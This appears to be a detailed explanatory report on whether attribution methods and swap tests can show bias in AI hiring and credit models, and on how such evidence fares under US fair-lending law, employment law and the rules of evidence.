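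Attribution could have picked out "softball", but a person would have had to recognise the word's connection to sex. Other proxies are more ambiguous. Derek Mobley, who is suing the software company Workday over its hiring tools, lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, on his CV. If "Morehouse" scored highly towards rejection, that would show that the college mattered but not why. The model might be responding to race, to the college's selectivity, to its location, or to a name that appears less often in the training data than "Harvard".

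A low score on a name can be seriously misleading. Suppose a model reads three versions of the same invented CV:

| Name on the CV | Decision score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lakisha Washington | 0.25 | Reject |
| No name | 0.22 | Reject |
| Emily Walsh | −0.20 | Advance |

Leave-one-out gives Lakisha Washington's name a score of only 0.25 − 0.22 = +0.03, even though the same CV would have advanced under the name Emily Walsh. The score is small because the model mostly rewards Emily's name rather than penalising Lakisha's. Emily's name scores −0.20 − 0.22 = −0.42 on her own file, which a reviewer who examined only rejected candidates' files would not see.

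Using Emily's name as the baseline instead of a blank would expose the difference, because Lakisha's name then scores +0.45. But someone would have to suspect that the names affect the decision before choosing that baseline.

### When it is spread over style and weak cues

Some files contain no word that reveals the protected attribute. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave language models statements in African American English and in standard American English, without stating the speaker's race. In a hypothetical criminal trial, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard American English.

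Dialect shows in spelling, verb forms and word choice throughout a text. Suppose a loan applicant's letter has 250 tokens, and the style of each adds 0.004 to the decision score. Together they add 1.0, but a single token scoring 0.47 for a late payment would rank first, and a coloured display would show the letter as almost white. Adding up the letter's scores would not isolate the effect of style, because each token's score combines style and content. Leave-one-out might not detect the 0.004 either, since deleting one token leaves 249 others in the same dialect.

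Signs of disability can be just as spread out across a CV. One plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday* alleges that hiring tools can infer health conditions from employment gaps, medical leave and patterns that suggest treatment and recovery, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris. A CV rarely mentions a gap, so a reader has to infer it from the dates when one job ended and the next began. Attribution can at best give those dates high scores.

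Deleting the obvious cues to a protected attribute from a file does not remove all the information about it. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) removed names and pronouns from almost 400,000 online biographies and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation. The classifiers still recognised some occupations more reliably for one sex than for the other, and the gaps followed the existing imbalance between men and women in those jobs. An employer that redacts names and then finds no suspicious attribution scores has therefore learned little about whether its model relies on a protected attribute.

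### Swap tests and what audits have found

A swap test measures the effect of an attribute more directly than token attribution does. The tester makes two copies of each application that differ only in the name or the stated attribute, runs the model on both, and counts how often the decision changes. Economists first used the method on human employers. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements with about 5,000 fictitious CVs. The CVs with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

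With n pairs of applications, let b be the number in which only the Black-named copy fails and c the number in which only the white-named copy fails. Then

difference in rejection rates = (b − c) / n, with a standard error of about √(b + c) / n

If the model rejects only the version with the Black name in 60 of 1,000 pairs, and only the version with the white name in 30, the rejection rates differ by 3 percentage points, with a standard error of just under 1 point. All 90 changed decisions matter too, because Title VII protects each candidate, whatever their race. Some changes may be due to chance if the model's answers vary between runs, so the tester should also compare its answers on identical copies.

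A swap test needs only the model's decisions, not its weights or log-probabilities, so it works on a closed model. But it covers only the cues the tester thought to swap. Attribution can suggest others, such as "softball", and a swap can then show whether they change decisions.

Audits of this kind have found bias in both directions. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) found that the models tested favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of cases and female-associated names in only 11.1%. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had models score about 361,000 CVs with randomised identities. Women scored higher than similarly qualified men, while Black men scored lower. These differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by an estimated 1 to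 3 percentage points.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that instructions to avoid bias worked in simple tests but failed once they added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men. Subtler cues such as college affiliations also biased the models, and the bias was not visible in their written reasoning.

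An employer should therefore run swap tests with its own instructions and job descriptions. It should repeat them when the model changes, because *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that bias can reverse between model generations.

Averages can also conceal bias. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study of hiring tools that can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role. If a tool favoured white names by 5 points for engineering jobs and Black names by 5 points for warehouse jobs, an audit that pooled equal numbers of both kinds of job would find no gap.

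Even a clear result does not settle whether disparate treatment occurred. It shows that the model responds to a name, but a court will usually want to know why the employer treated the candidate worse. The employer may not have known about the model's response, and a recruiter may have rejected the candidate without relying on the model.

### Why one applicant's scores cannot show disparate impact

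Suppose an employer's model rejects everyone with less than two years in their latest job and ignores everything else. If 800 of 1,000 male applicants and 560 of 1,000 female applicants pass, women pass at 70% of the men's rate. Guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978 generally treat a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact.

Attribution identifies length of employment as the reason for all 640 rejections. A rejected woman's attribution scores look just like those of a rejected man with the same work history. Swap tests don't reveal the disparity either, because changing the name changes no decision. The disparity is visible only when women's and men's pass rates are compared.

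The disparity does not by itself make the practice unlawful, because the employer can try to show that the two-year requirement is related to the job and necessary for the business. To do so, the employer needs evidence of how well people with short and long periods of employment perform, which attribution does not provide.

Once somebody has found a disparity, though, attribution can help to locate its source. If the method is complete and everyone has the same baseline, the gap between the groups' average decision scores splits exactly into one part for each factor:

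average s(women) − average s(men) = Σᵢ [average φᵢ(women) − average φᵢ(men)]

Here φᵢ is the attribution of factor i. In another invented case, the averages might look like this:

| Factor | Men | Women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of employment | 0.2 | 0.7 | +0.5 |
| Qualifications | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Location | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 0.6 | 1.0 | +0.4 |

The employer should look at length of employment first, because it accounts for more than the whole gap. Any errors in the individual scores carry over into these averages. The averages also explain only the gap in scores, which may differ from the gap in rejections.

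The calculation also requires knowing each person's group, which companies often don't know. Outside mortgage lending, Regulation B generally forbids lenders from asking applicants about their race or sex, so analysts often estimate race from surnames and addresses.

### Tests of attribution as a bias detector

The most direct test comes from hate speech detection. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) examined whether attributions on words naming a social group could identify biased predictions, meaning those that change when another group is named instead. The attributions did this well, and using them in training also helped reduce bias. But they were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models.

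So a lender could reasonably use attribution to flag individual decisions for investigation, but not to decide which vendor's model is fairer. Posts in hate speech datasets often name the group, so the good result mainly supports using attribution to detect reliance on attributes stated in the text. It provides little evidence that attribution would detect reliance on proxies such as a college or a dialect.

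The closest evidence on cues with no single location, such as writing style, comes from images. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on artificial cues and checked whether explanations exposed them, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. The explanations were ineffective when the user did not know what to look for, especially for diffuse cues like a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes pointed to cues that the model did not use.

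*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler et al., 2024) found that explanations helped participants detect bias when a model used a protected attribute directly, but not when it used a proxy. In both cases, explanations tended to make participants agree more with the biased model. A company can also deliberately produce explanations that hide its model's reliance on a protected attribute.

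A language model that turns attribution scores into prose can add misleading statements about protected attributes. Van den Bulck and colleagues kept these attributes out of their credit, employment and education models, so the attributes had no SHAP scores. They then generated explanations with the person's real attributes disclosed to the language model, with all of them withheld, and with one of them swapped.

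GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 27.9% of explanations for students in poor health and 1.8% for other students. Nearly half of these mentions described health as affecting the outcome, although the prompt stated that the predictive model had not used health. A student who read this would suspect discrimination that had not happened. The label itself caused the difference, since a rating of bad health raised mentions from 2% to 44% in the swap comparison.

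A language model's assurance that protected attributes had played no part in a decision was no better as evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added such a disclaimer to 38% of explanations for non-white law-school applicants, but to only 12% for white applicants. When the non-white applicants were relabelled as white, their figure fell to 10%. The disclaimers were true in this experiment, but the language model was repeating its prompt and hadn't tested the claim. The disclaimers also took up space in the explanations. Explanations for non-white applicants covered 14.7% of the less important factors when the language model saw their race, compared with 28.0% when it didn't.

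The same experiment shows why a swap test can miss a disparity between groups. GPT-4o mini correctly described the direction of the most important factor for 34% of younger employees and 67% of older ones. Relabelling the younger employees as older barely changed their figure, which became 32%. The errors came from their short work experience, which the model misinterpreted whatever age it was given. Withholding age could not have fixed this, just as removing names from CVs cannot fix a rule requiring two years' employment that excludes more women than men.

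### Disparate impact under the 2026 credit rule

The distinction between treatment and impact now matters more in federal credit law. Since 21 July 2026, Regulation B has stated that ECOA does not provide for the "effects test", an older name for disparate impact. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the CFPB found no language about effects in ECOA's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other attributes. The CFPB also worried that impact liability could push lenders to weigh race in ways that conflict with the Constitution.

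A new comment, 6(a)-2, covers proxies. Criteria that look neutral are unlawful only if they stand in for a protected attribute and someone designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of that attribute. A high attribution score on a postcode might show that the postcode influenced a refusal, but it cannot show what the lender intended. A lender that chose its model for accuracy and never considered the postcode's link to race would have a good defence under this comment.

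A lender that discovers the link and keeps using the model is in a weaker legal position. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about sex discrimination, the Supreme Court distinguished acting "because of" a harmful effect from acting "in spite of" it. By that standard, knowing about the link would probably not prove intent by itself, but a court could infer intent if the lender had no convincing business reason to keep the criterion.

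Under the new rule, attribution is most legally useful when the file states race or sex and the model responds to it, because the lender can't call that criterion neutral. Even then, a swap test is better evidence that the attribute changed the decision.

The rule may not last. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged it in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Rouzer writes for NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs with the Legal Defense Fund. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts this as the second suit against the rule. Borrowers can also sue lenders under ECOA and argue that the statute covers disparate impact. The CFPB's view would not bind the courts, which since *Loper Bright* (2024) no longer have to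 defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

Other laws still cover disparate impact in lending. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* cites the Fair Housing Act, which applies to mortgages, and state fair lending laws. On the day the CFPB published its rule, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful in the state. New Jersey has a new disparate-impact rule, but the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it forces lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

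Federal enforcement of disparate-impact law has shrunk more than the law itself. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August. In 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, which covers employment, so an agency cannot remove it by changing a regulation. Job applicants can still bring these claims themselves, and the largest test of them so far involves hiring software.

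### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI tools and was rejected every time. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that some rejections allegedly came within hours, which the plaintiffs regard as a sign of automated screening.

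Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that Mobley wants to hold Workday liable as an "agent" of the employers, not as his prospective employer. In July 2024 the court let the disparate-impact claims proceed on that basis but rejected the claims that Workday intended its tools to discriminate.

On 16 May 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people must opt into. According to Holland & Knight (2025), the action covers applicants aged 40 or over who were denied employment recommendations through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) adds that Mobley had to meet only a lenient standard. Lin found that he had sufficiently alleged a "unified policy", namely the use of Workday's AI recommendation system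 to screen and rank applicants.

Lin's latest ruling came on 22 June 2026. Claims Journal reports that she let claims under California law proceed even for people outside the state who had applied for jobs elsewhere, because Workday had allegedly taken part in the unlawful conduct from its Californian headquarters. She also refused to dismiss the claim about "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in employment. According to Duane Morris, Workday had argued only that the plaintiff was not permitted to add that claim at that stage. The ruling therefore did not decide whether such gaps are proxies or whether the allegation was strong enough. Lin dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

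Workday says its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". Attribution and swap tests could help check that statement, at least for traits that a CV states or strongly implies. But the plaintiffs could win even if the statement is true, because neutral qualifications can have a disparate impact, as in the hypothetical two-year rule.

The dispute has therefore turned to group outcomes. On 14 September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings of 10 November in which Workday opposed certification and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of these people. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs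 obtained contain no ages, and gave no opinion on causation.

If that is right, the age claim has a serious gap. Attribution could not fill it, because even a perfectly accurate attribution score for the graduation year on every CV would not show how many older and younger applicants the tools screened out. An expert might estimate ages from graduation years and then compare pass rates, much as lenders' analysts estimate race from surnames.

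Workday also argues, less convincingly, that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. People who join a lawsuit about rejections will mostly report rejections, so this similarity is poor evidence that the features made no difference. A proper comparison would need the pass rates of all applicants at both sets of employers.

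Workday also says that two companies built the three features at issue, using different training data, and that each customer configures them. This would make testing harder, since results from a swap test or an attribution on one employer's configuration might not hold for another's. Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

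## Does instability weaken attributions as evidence in court?

Instability weakens attributions as evidence, but some kinds matter far more than others. A lender can reduce the random error in its scores by repeating the calculation, but this doesn't remove the differences caused by the choice of baseline or method, which an opposing expert would probably attack first. The damage also depends on who uses the scores, because a lender has to defend a complete list of reasons, while an applicant may only need to show that one of them is false.

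### Why the same refusal gets different scores

Suppose a lender ranks the factors behind a refusal, and an expert for the applicant gets a different ranking two years later. There are six likely causes:

| Cause | Example | Do more runs help? |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The software deletes a different random set of words | Yes |
| Wording and order | "Employed 4 months" becomes "Started work in August" | No |
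| Tokenisation | A newer model splits "12500" into different tokens | No |
| Baseline | An average applicant replaces a blank text | No |
| Method | LIME replaces SHAP | No |
| Model update | The provider changes the model but keeps its name | No |

Sampled Shapley values and LIME both depend on random choices, so two runs on the same file give different scores. Software can hide this variation by using a fixed seed, a starting number that makes it repeat the same choices. Every run then produces the same scores with the same errors, so a lender that shows a court ten matching runs from one seed has not shown how precise the scores are.

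The model can also add randomness, most obviously when it writes out its reasoning before answering. Even without this reasoning, a hosted model may return slightly different probabilities for the same text, because the provider's servers process requests in groups and rounding errors depend on the grouping.

Sengupta and colleagues paraphrased prompts to language models and compared the attribution scores before and after. The rank correlation was 0.69 on average, where 1 means the same order, and 86% of the five highest-scoring parts of the prompt stayed in the top five. If a lender's factors changed as much, rewording an application would often replace one of its top five. These figures cover only one method, the one that gives repeated information a low score.

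Smaller models show a similar effect. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) tested BERT, a language model from 2018, on sentences from film reviews. Paraphrasing the sentences lowered a stability score based on SHAP by about 14%. The score fell even where BERT's classification stayed the same.

The size of the effect also depends on what a method is used to find. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) trained a detector to find which part of a conversation had led a chatbot to give an unsafe answer. After paraphrasing, its score for finding the right turn fell from 61.9 to 46.9 out of 100, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Its score for finding the right words fell only from 91.4 to 88.0. This evidence is indirect, because the detector is not a token attribution method. Still, a vendor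 that reports one reassuring stability figure may have measured the easier task.

Attributions may change after a paraphrase because the model's own output changed. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which models' answers shifted when researchers reworded a question or reversed the order of the answer options. Larger models were generally more robust but still sensitive. If a lender's model responds differently to "Employed 4 months" and "Started work in August", faithful attribution scores must differ too. The notice then has a deeper problem, because it gives "length of employment" as a reason when the model was partly responding to the wording. The lender should therefore compare the decision scores for the two versions before blaming the attribution software.

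Tokenisation causes less trouble because a given model always splits a given text in the same way, so differences arise only when the model or the formatting changes. A lender can avoid most of them by scoring whole factors rather than individual tokens. *CafGa* (2025) presents a tool that lets users group words themselves. Participants rated the explanations that people built with it as the most helpful in 64% of comparisons. But a helpful grouping may not be faithful to the model, and two experts may group the same file differently.

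The choice of baseline can determine whether an input gets any credit at all. Integrated gradients scored the invented applicant's late payment at either 2 or 0, depending on the baseline. Neither score is a mistake, because each measures the payment's contribution relative to a different baseline. An expert who reports a score without stating the baseline has therefore not said what the score measures.

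A silent model update is the hardest cause of instability to detect, because the rerun explains a different model from the one that scored the application. The lender can partly protect itself by saving the original decision score. If the application originally scored 1.10 and now scores 0.70, and repeated runs vary by only 0.02, the model or its settings have changed. A matching score suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model is the same.

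### How often two factors swap places

Suppose two factors compete for the last place in a notice. Over many runs, overdue card debt averages 0.30 and short employment 0.27. In any single run, each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the lender averages n runs, the chance that the two come out in the wrong order is

probability of a swap = Φ(−d / (σ × √(2/n)))

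where d is the true gap of 0.03, σ is 0.05 and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value.

| Runs averaged | Standard error of each score | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 34% |
| 5 | 0.022 | 17% |
| 25 | 0.010 | 1.7% |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.001% |

A lender that relied on single runs would name the wrong factor in about a third of cases like this. If the two factors were ranked first and second instead, swapping them would do no harm, because a notice does not have to rank its reasons.

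The lender needs many more runs when the scores are closer. With averages of 0.30 and 0.29, it would need 225 runs to reduce the risk to 1.7%. If the two factors really are equal, no number of runs will separate them, and the lender should name both.

Assuming independent errors understates how often the ranking flips. In the sampled Shapley values for the invented lender, whichever of the late payment and the short employment came first received all the credit, so one score was too high exactly when the other was too low. With mirrored errors and the same standard deviation, the ranking flips in 38% of single runs and in 7% of averages over 25 runs. The lender can avoid any assumption about independence by recording the difference between the two factors' scores in each run and calculating the standard error of that difference.

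Now suppose the lender used all applicants as the baseline, but the applicant's expert uses only those who were narrowly approved and gets 0.22 for the card debt and 0.31 for employment. More runs would make each side surer of its own ranking without settling which factor belongs in the notice, so with 10,000 runs both experts could report tiny margins of error and still disagree. A judge who hears "plus or minus 0.0005" could easily mistake it for the accuracy of the reason, when it only measures how closely the results would match if the runs were repeated with the same settings.

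### The disagreement problem

Researchers call conflicts between explanation methods the disagreement problem. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) introduced the name in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, for which they interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

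The interviewees did not mind that the scores differed, since 24 of them thought scores from different methods weren't comparable. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the decision. One had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial and another in which it counted against the denial. If a lender gave the first explanation as its reason for a denial, an opponent could present the second in court.

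Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

In Pratama and Tseng's loan data, feature agreement between SHAP and LIME was 0.8 for the top 10 features (k = 10) but only 0.33 for the top 3 (k = 3). An expert can therefore make the two methods look consistent or inconsistent by choosing k. For a notice with four reasons, k should be 4, and a shared factor should count only if both methods agree on the direction of its effect.

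The researchers also compared six methods on four datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed. They then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. None of this work involved today's language models, but a lender's opponent would probably still cite the 86% figure in cross-examination.

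One proposed remedy is to train models so that explanation methods agree about them, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does. A lender might then face fewer questions about conflicting explanations, but agreement doesn't show that the explanations are correct. Gradient times input and leave-one-out agreed perfectly on the invented applicant, and both missed the facts that were enough to refuse her.

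### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

A party that wants to rely on attribution in a federal court will normally need an expert to present it, and must meet Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. It has to show that, more likely than not:

1. the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury;
2. the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data;
3. the testimony is the product of reliable principles and methods;
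4. the expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that his committee, which drafts changes to the rules, added the "more likely than not" standard to the text in 2023. Many courts had treated the four requirements as questions about how much weight expert evidence deserved, not about whether to admit it.

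Judges still assess reliability using the factors from the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). They ask whether the method is testable and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant experts accept it. No single factor is decisive, and judges may adapt the list to the kind of evidence.

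Attribution does best on testing. An opposing expert with access to the model can repeat a deletion and check whether the score falls by 0.63. Planted rules like Delaunay's offer another test. But success on medical notes would be weak evidence that attribution works on one lender's loan files, so the expert should run such tests on the lender's model with applications in its usual format.

The peer-reviewed literature on SHAP and integrated gradients helps both sides. Researchers have studied the two methods for nearly a decade, and they have proved that both can do no better than guessing on some questions.

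The error rate is the weakest point. An expert can calculate the sampling error, but a court would want to know how often the method attributes a decision to a factor that wasn't a principal reason. A lender that has tested its own system on several hundred artificial refusals with known reasons will be in a much better position than one that cites a published average.

The lack of an accepted standard for the baseline, the units or the number of runs also weakens token attributions as evidence. A written protocol covering these choices would help if a lender had adopted it before the dispute.

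Whether attribution methods are generally accepted depends on what experts are supposed to have accepted them for. Every data scientist whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed used attribution at work to understand models and explain them to customers and managers. This shows that the methods are in common use, but not that experts accept a SHAP ranking as proof of why a particular person was refused.

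An expert is therefore safest making a narrow statement, such as that replacing "4 months" with the employment details of 50 just-approved applicants lowered the decision score by 0.5 on average. To say that length of employment was a principal reason, the expert must also justify the baseline, the grouping and the cut-off. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court let judges exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion, so a judge could reasonably admit the statement about the score and exclude the one about the principal reason.

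State courts have their own tests, and some, including New York's, mainly consider whether a technique is generally accepted. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York trust dispute, an expert had used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to check a calculation and could not recall what he had asked it. The judge put an investment question to Copilot on three court computers and got three answers, all within about 0.3% of one another. He wrote that any variation called the tool's reliability into question. That seems too strict for a method with a known margin of error, but Copilot's answers came without one.

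### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to experts, but it is less clear what happens if a lender's compliance manager who knows nothing about SHAP gives the court a printed chart of scores. The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The first version would have applied Rule 702's four requirements to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if the same evidence would count as expert testimony when given by a person.

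The rule is not in force. The committee published it for comment in August 2025, over the objection of the Department of Justice, which thought Rule 702 was already enough. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) heard testimony at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* summarises the main complaints: trial lawyers feared that the rule would cover routine evidence, such as location data and surveillance footage, and others worried that poorer litigants couldn't afford the technical experts it would require.

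In May 2026, the committee rewrote the rule but did not recommend adopting it. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all machine output, and it requires notice to the other side and, ordinarily, an expert. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The draft would need another round of public comment.

The proposed rule on AI evidence may never be adopted. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from LCJ, a group that represents corporate defendants, describes an October symposium called partly to decide whether the rule was necessary. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the committee opened its 15 October meeting in Boston with a panel on deepfakes. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are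 "inching toward mothballing" their work on AI rules.

The law professor Jeffrey Bellin has suggested treating AI output as hearsay, an out-of-court statement that witnesses generally may not repeat in court (abstract reproduced in Solum 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). The hearsay rules have many exceptions for reliable statements, so courts would still admit some AI output. Furman's committee doubted that the present hearsay rule covers AI, since the usual remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

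Even if courts adopted the new draft, the parties could argue about whether it covers attribution. The draft defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. The lender's model plainly fits that definition, but attribution software may not, because it measures such a system.

A lender can introduce the model's output "deny" to prove that it refused a loan. Whether the model predicts well doesn't matter for this purpose, because the lender isn't asking the court to believe that the applicant was a bad risk. But when the lender introduces the attribution scores, it is asking the court to believe them, so their reliability is the central issue.

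The note attached to the draft is useful whether or not the rule is adopted. It directs judges to ask whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators have had access, and whether somebody can reproduce or audit the output. If nobody can explain a process, the court should usually find its reliability unproven, but validation studies showing a low error rate can change that finding. Attribution software has an advantage here because an expert can explain every step of its arithmetic, even when nobody can explain the language model, but the software still lacks validation.

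### A lender, a plaintiff and a regulator

A lender defending its notice needs the most from attribution, because it has to show that each reason it gave was a principal one and that it left none out. Every reasonable baseline that brings a new factor into the top four helps the applicant. The lender's best evidence is a set of scores computed before it sent the notice, because scores computed for the lawsuit raise the suspicion that someone chose the settings to match the reasons given. The lender can also report scores under several settings. If the same four factors lead under three baselines and two methods, the opposing expert will find the ranking much harder to challenge, although different methods can miss the same factor.

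An applicant who wants to prove a stated reason false has an easier task. If her notice says "length of employment", her expert can replace "4 months" with "10 years" and run the model again. If the decision score hardly changes, the reason looks false. The lender will reply that another fact was masking the effect, as the late payment did for the invented applicant, so the expert should repeat the test with the other weaknesses in her application removed. If employment makes no difference in any combination, the lender has little basis for defending the stated reason.

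The applicant doesn't have to identify the true reason. She only has to persuade the court that her account is more likely true than not. In a hiring case, a false reason can also support a claim of discrimination. Her expert can use the lender's own method to show that the ranking changes with a setting nobody can justify. But she first has to obtain the model or supervised access to it, and if an outside provider runs it, she may need a court order against that provider, which isn't a party to the case.

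Rule 702 applies in court, so it doesn't limit what a regulator's examiners may look at when they examine a lender. They can choose the baseline themselves and apply it to thousands of refusals. Averaging the scores then largely cancels out random errors, but not errors built into the method. Examiners could also use the scores to choose which refusals to investigate. If the scores conflict with the reason given in the notice for 300 of 5,000 refusals, examiners can rerun those 300 with the stated reason changed. If the agency later sues in federal court, its expert evidence has to meet Rule 702, and the reruns would be stronger evidence than the scores.

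### Explanations between adversaries

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that attribution is the wrong tool for disputes like these. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may sue. Their argument has four steps:

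1. The bank knows that the customer might use the explanation against it, so it has no incentive to reveal how the model really works.
2. A complex model allows many different explanations of one decision, depending on the method and its settings.
3. The bank can choose the explanation that suits it, and the customer can't detect the choice.
4. An outside examiner can at best check whether the explanation is consistent with the decision. If the examiner has enough access to do more, it is better to test the decisions directly.

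They conclude that a society unwilling to give companies this much discretion should forbid them to use such models for these decisions.

With three attribution methods, three baselines and two ways of grouping the facts, the bank can choose from 18 rankings. Suppose a factor it would rather not disclose has a 10% chance of missing the top four in each. If the rankings were independent, the chance that the factor misses the top four in at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Real rankings resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower, but the customer sees only the list the bank picked. Bordt and colleagues assumed a model with dozens or hundreds of named inputs. With free text, the bank has even more choices because it also decides what counts as a factor.

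One reply is that courts often accept imperfect statistical evidence from parties with an interest in the result. In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), a pay discrimination case, the Supreme Court held that a regression could be evidence even though it left out some relevant variables. As with attribution, whoever runs a regression chooses among many versions, but the other side gets the data, runs its own version and cross-examines the expert.

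DNA software is a closer comparison. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), the Sixth Circuit allowed evidence from STRmix, a program that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a suspect. STRmix uses random sampling, so repeated runs give slightly different figures. But laboratories can estimate how often it wrongly implicates someone by testing it on mixtures made from known people's DNA.

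The reply answers part of the argument. The lender's discretion over settings does much less harm in court than in a notice, because the opponent can find out which settings the lender tried and try others. Bordt and colleagues are therefore most persuasive about the notice, which an applicant usually reads alone and without access to the model. Their fourth step also holds in court, because once an expert can run the model, changing the stated fact and seeing whether the decision changes is usually more convincing than any ranking.

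Unlike DNA analysis, attribution has not been tested extensively on realistic cases with known answers. A lender that defends attribution by pointing to regressions and DNA analysis is therefore relying on validation of other methods.

### What to keep for a rerun

An opponent can test a lender's scores only if someone can run the same model on the same text again. For each refusal, the lender should keep:

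- the exact text the model received, including the instruction, the formatting and any documents that software added to the file;
- the model's exact version, or for an open model a copy of the weights and of the program that splits text into tokens;
- the settings, the seed, any written reasoning, and the probabilities of "deny" and "approve" at the time;
- the version of the attribution software, the definitions of the factors, the baseline, and the score from every run as well as the average;
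- the rule for choosing reasons, the final notice and a record of what any human reviewer did.

If the baseline consists of 50 other applicants' files, the lender has to keep those files too, and a court may need to protect the applicants' privacy.

Keeping the model available for later tests can be difficult. A lender with an open model can store the weights indefinitely, but one that rents a closed model depends on the provider, which may retire the version or stop returning log-probabilities. The lender can save its attribution scores on the day of the decision, but it can't use them to answer new questions, such as what a different baseline would have shown. A lender that rents should ask for a dated version and a contractual right to rerun it for several years. If the provider won't agree, the lender should run the alternative baselines and methods when it denies credit.

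The legal minimum for keeping records is often too short. Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep a consumer's application, the information used to evaluate it and the notice for 25 months, but applicants generally have five years to sue under ECOA. Federal rules require private employers to keep job applications for only one year, or until the case ends if somebody files a charge. California requires employers to keep applications for four years, along with data from automated decision systems.

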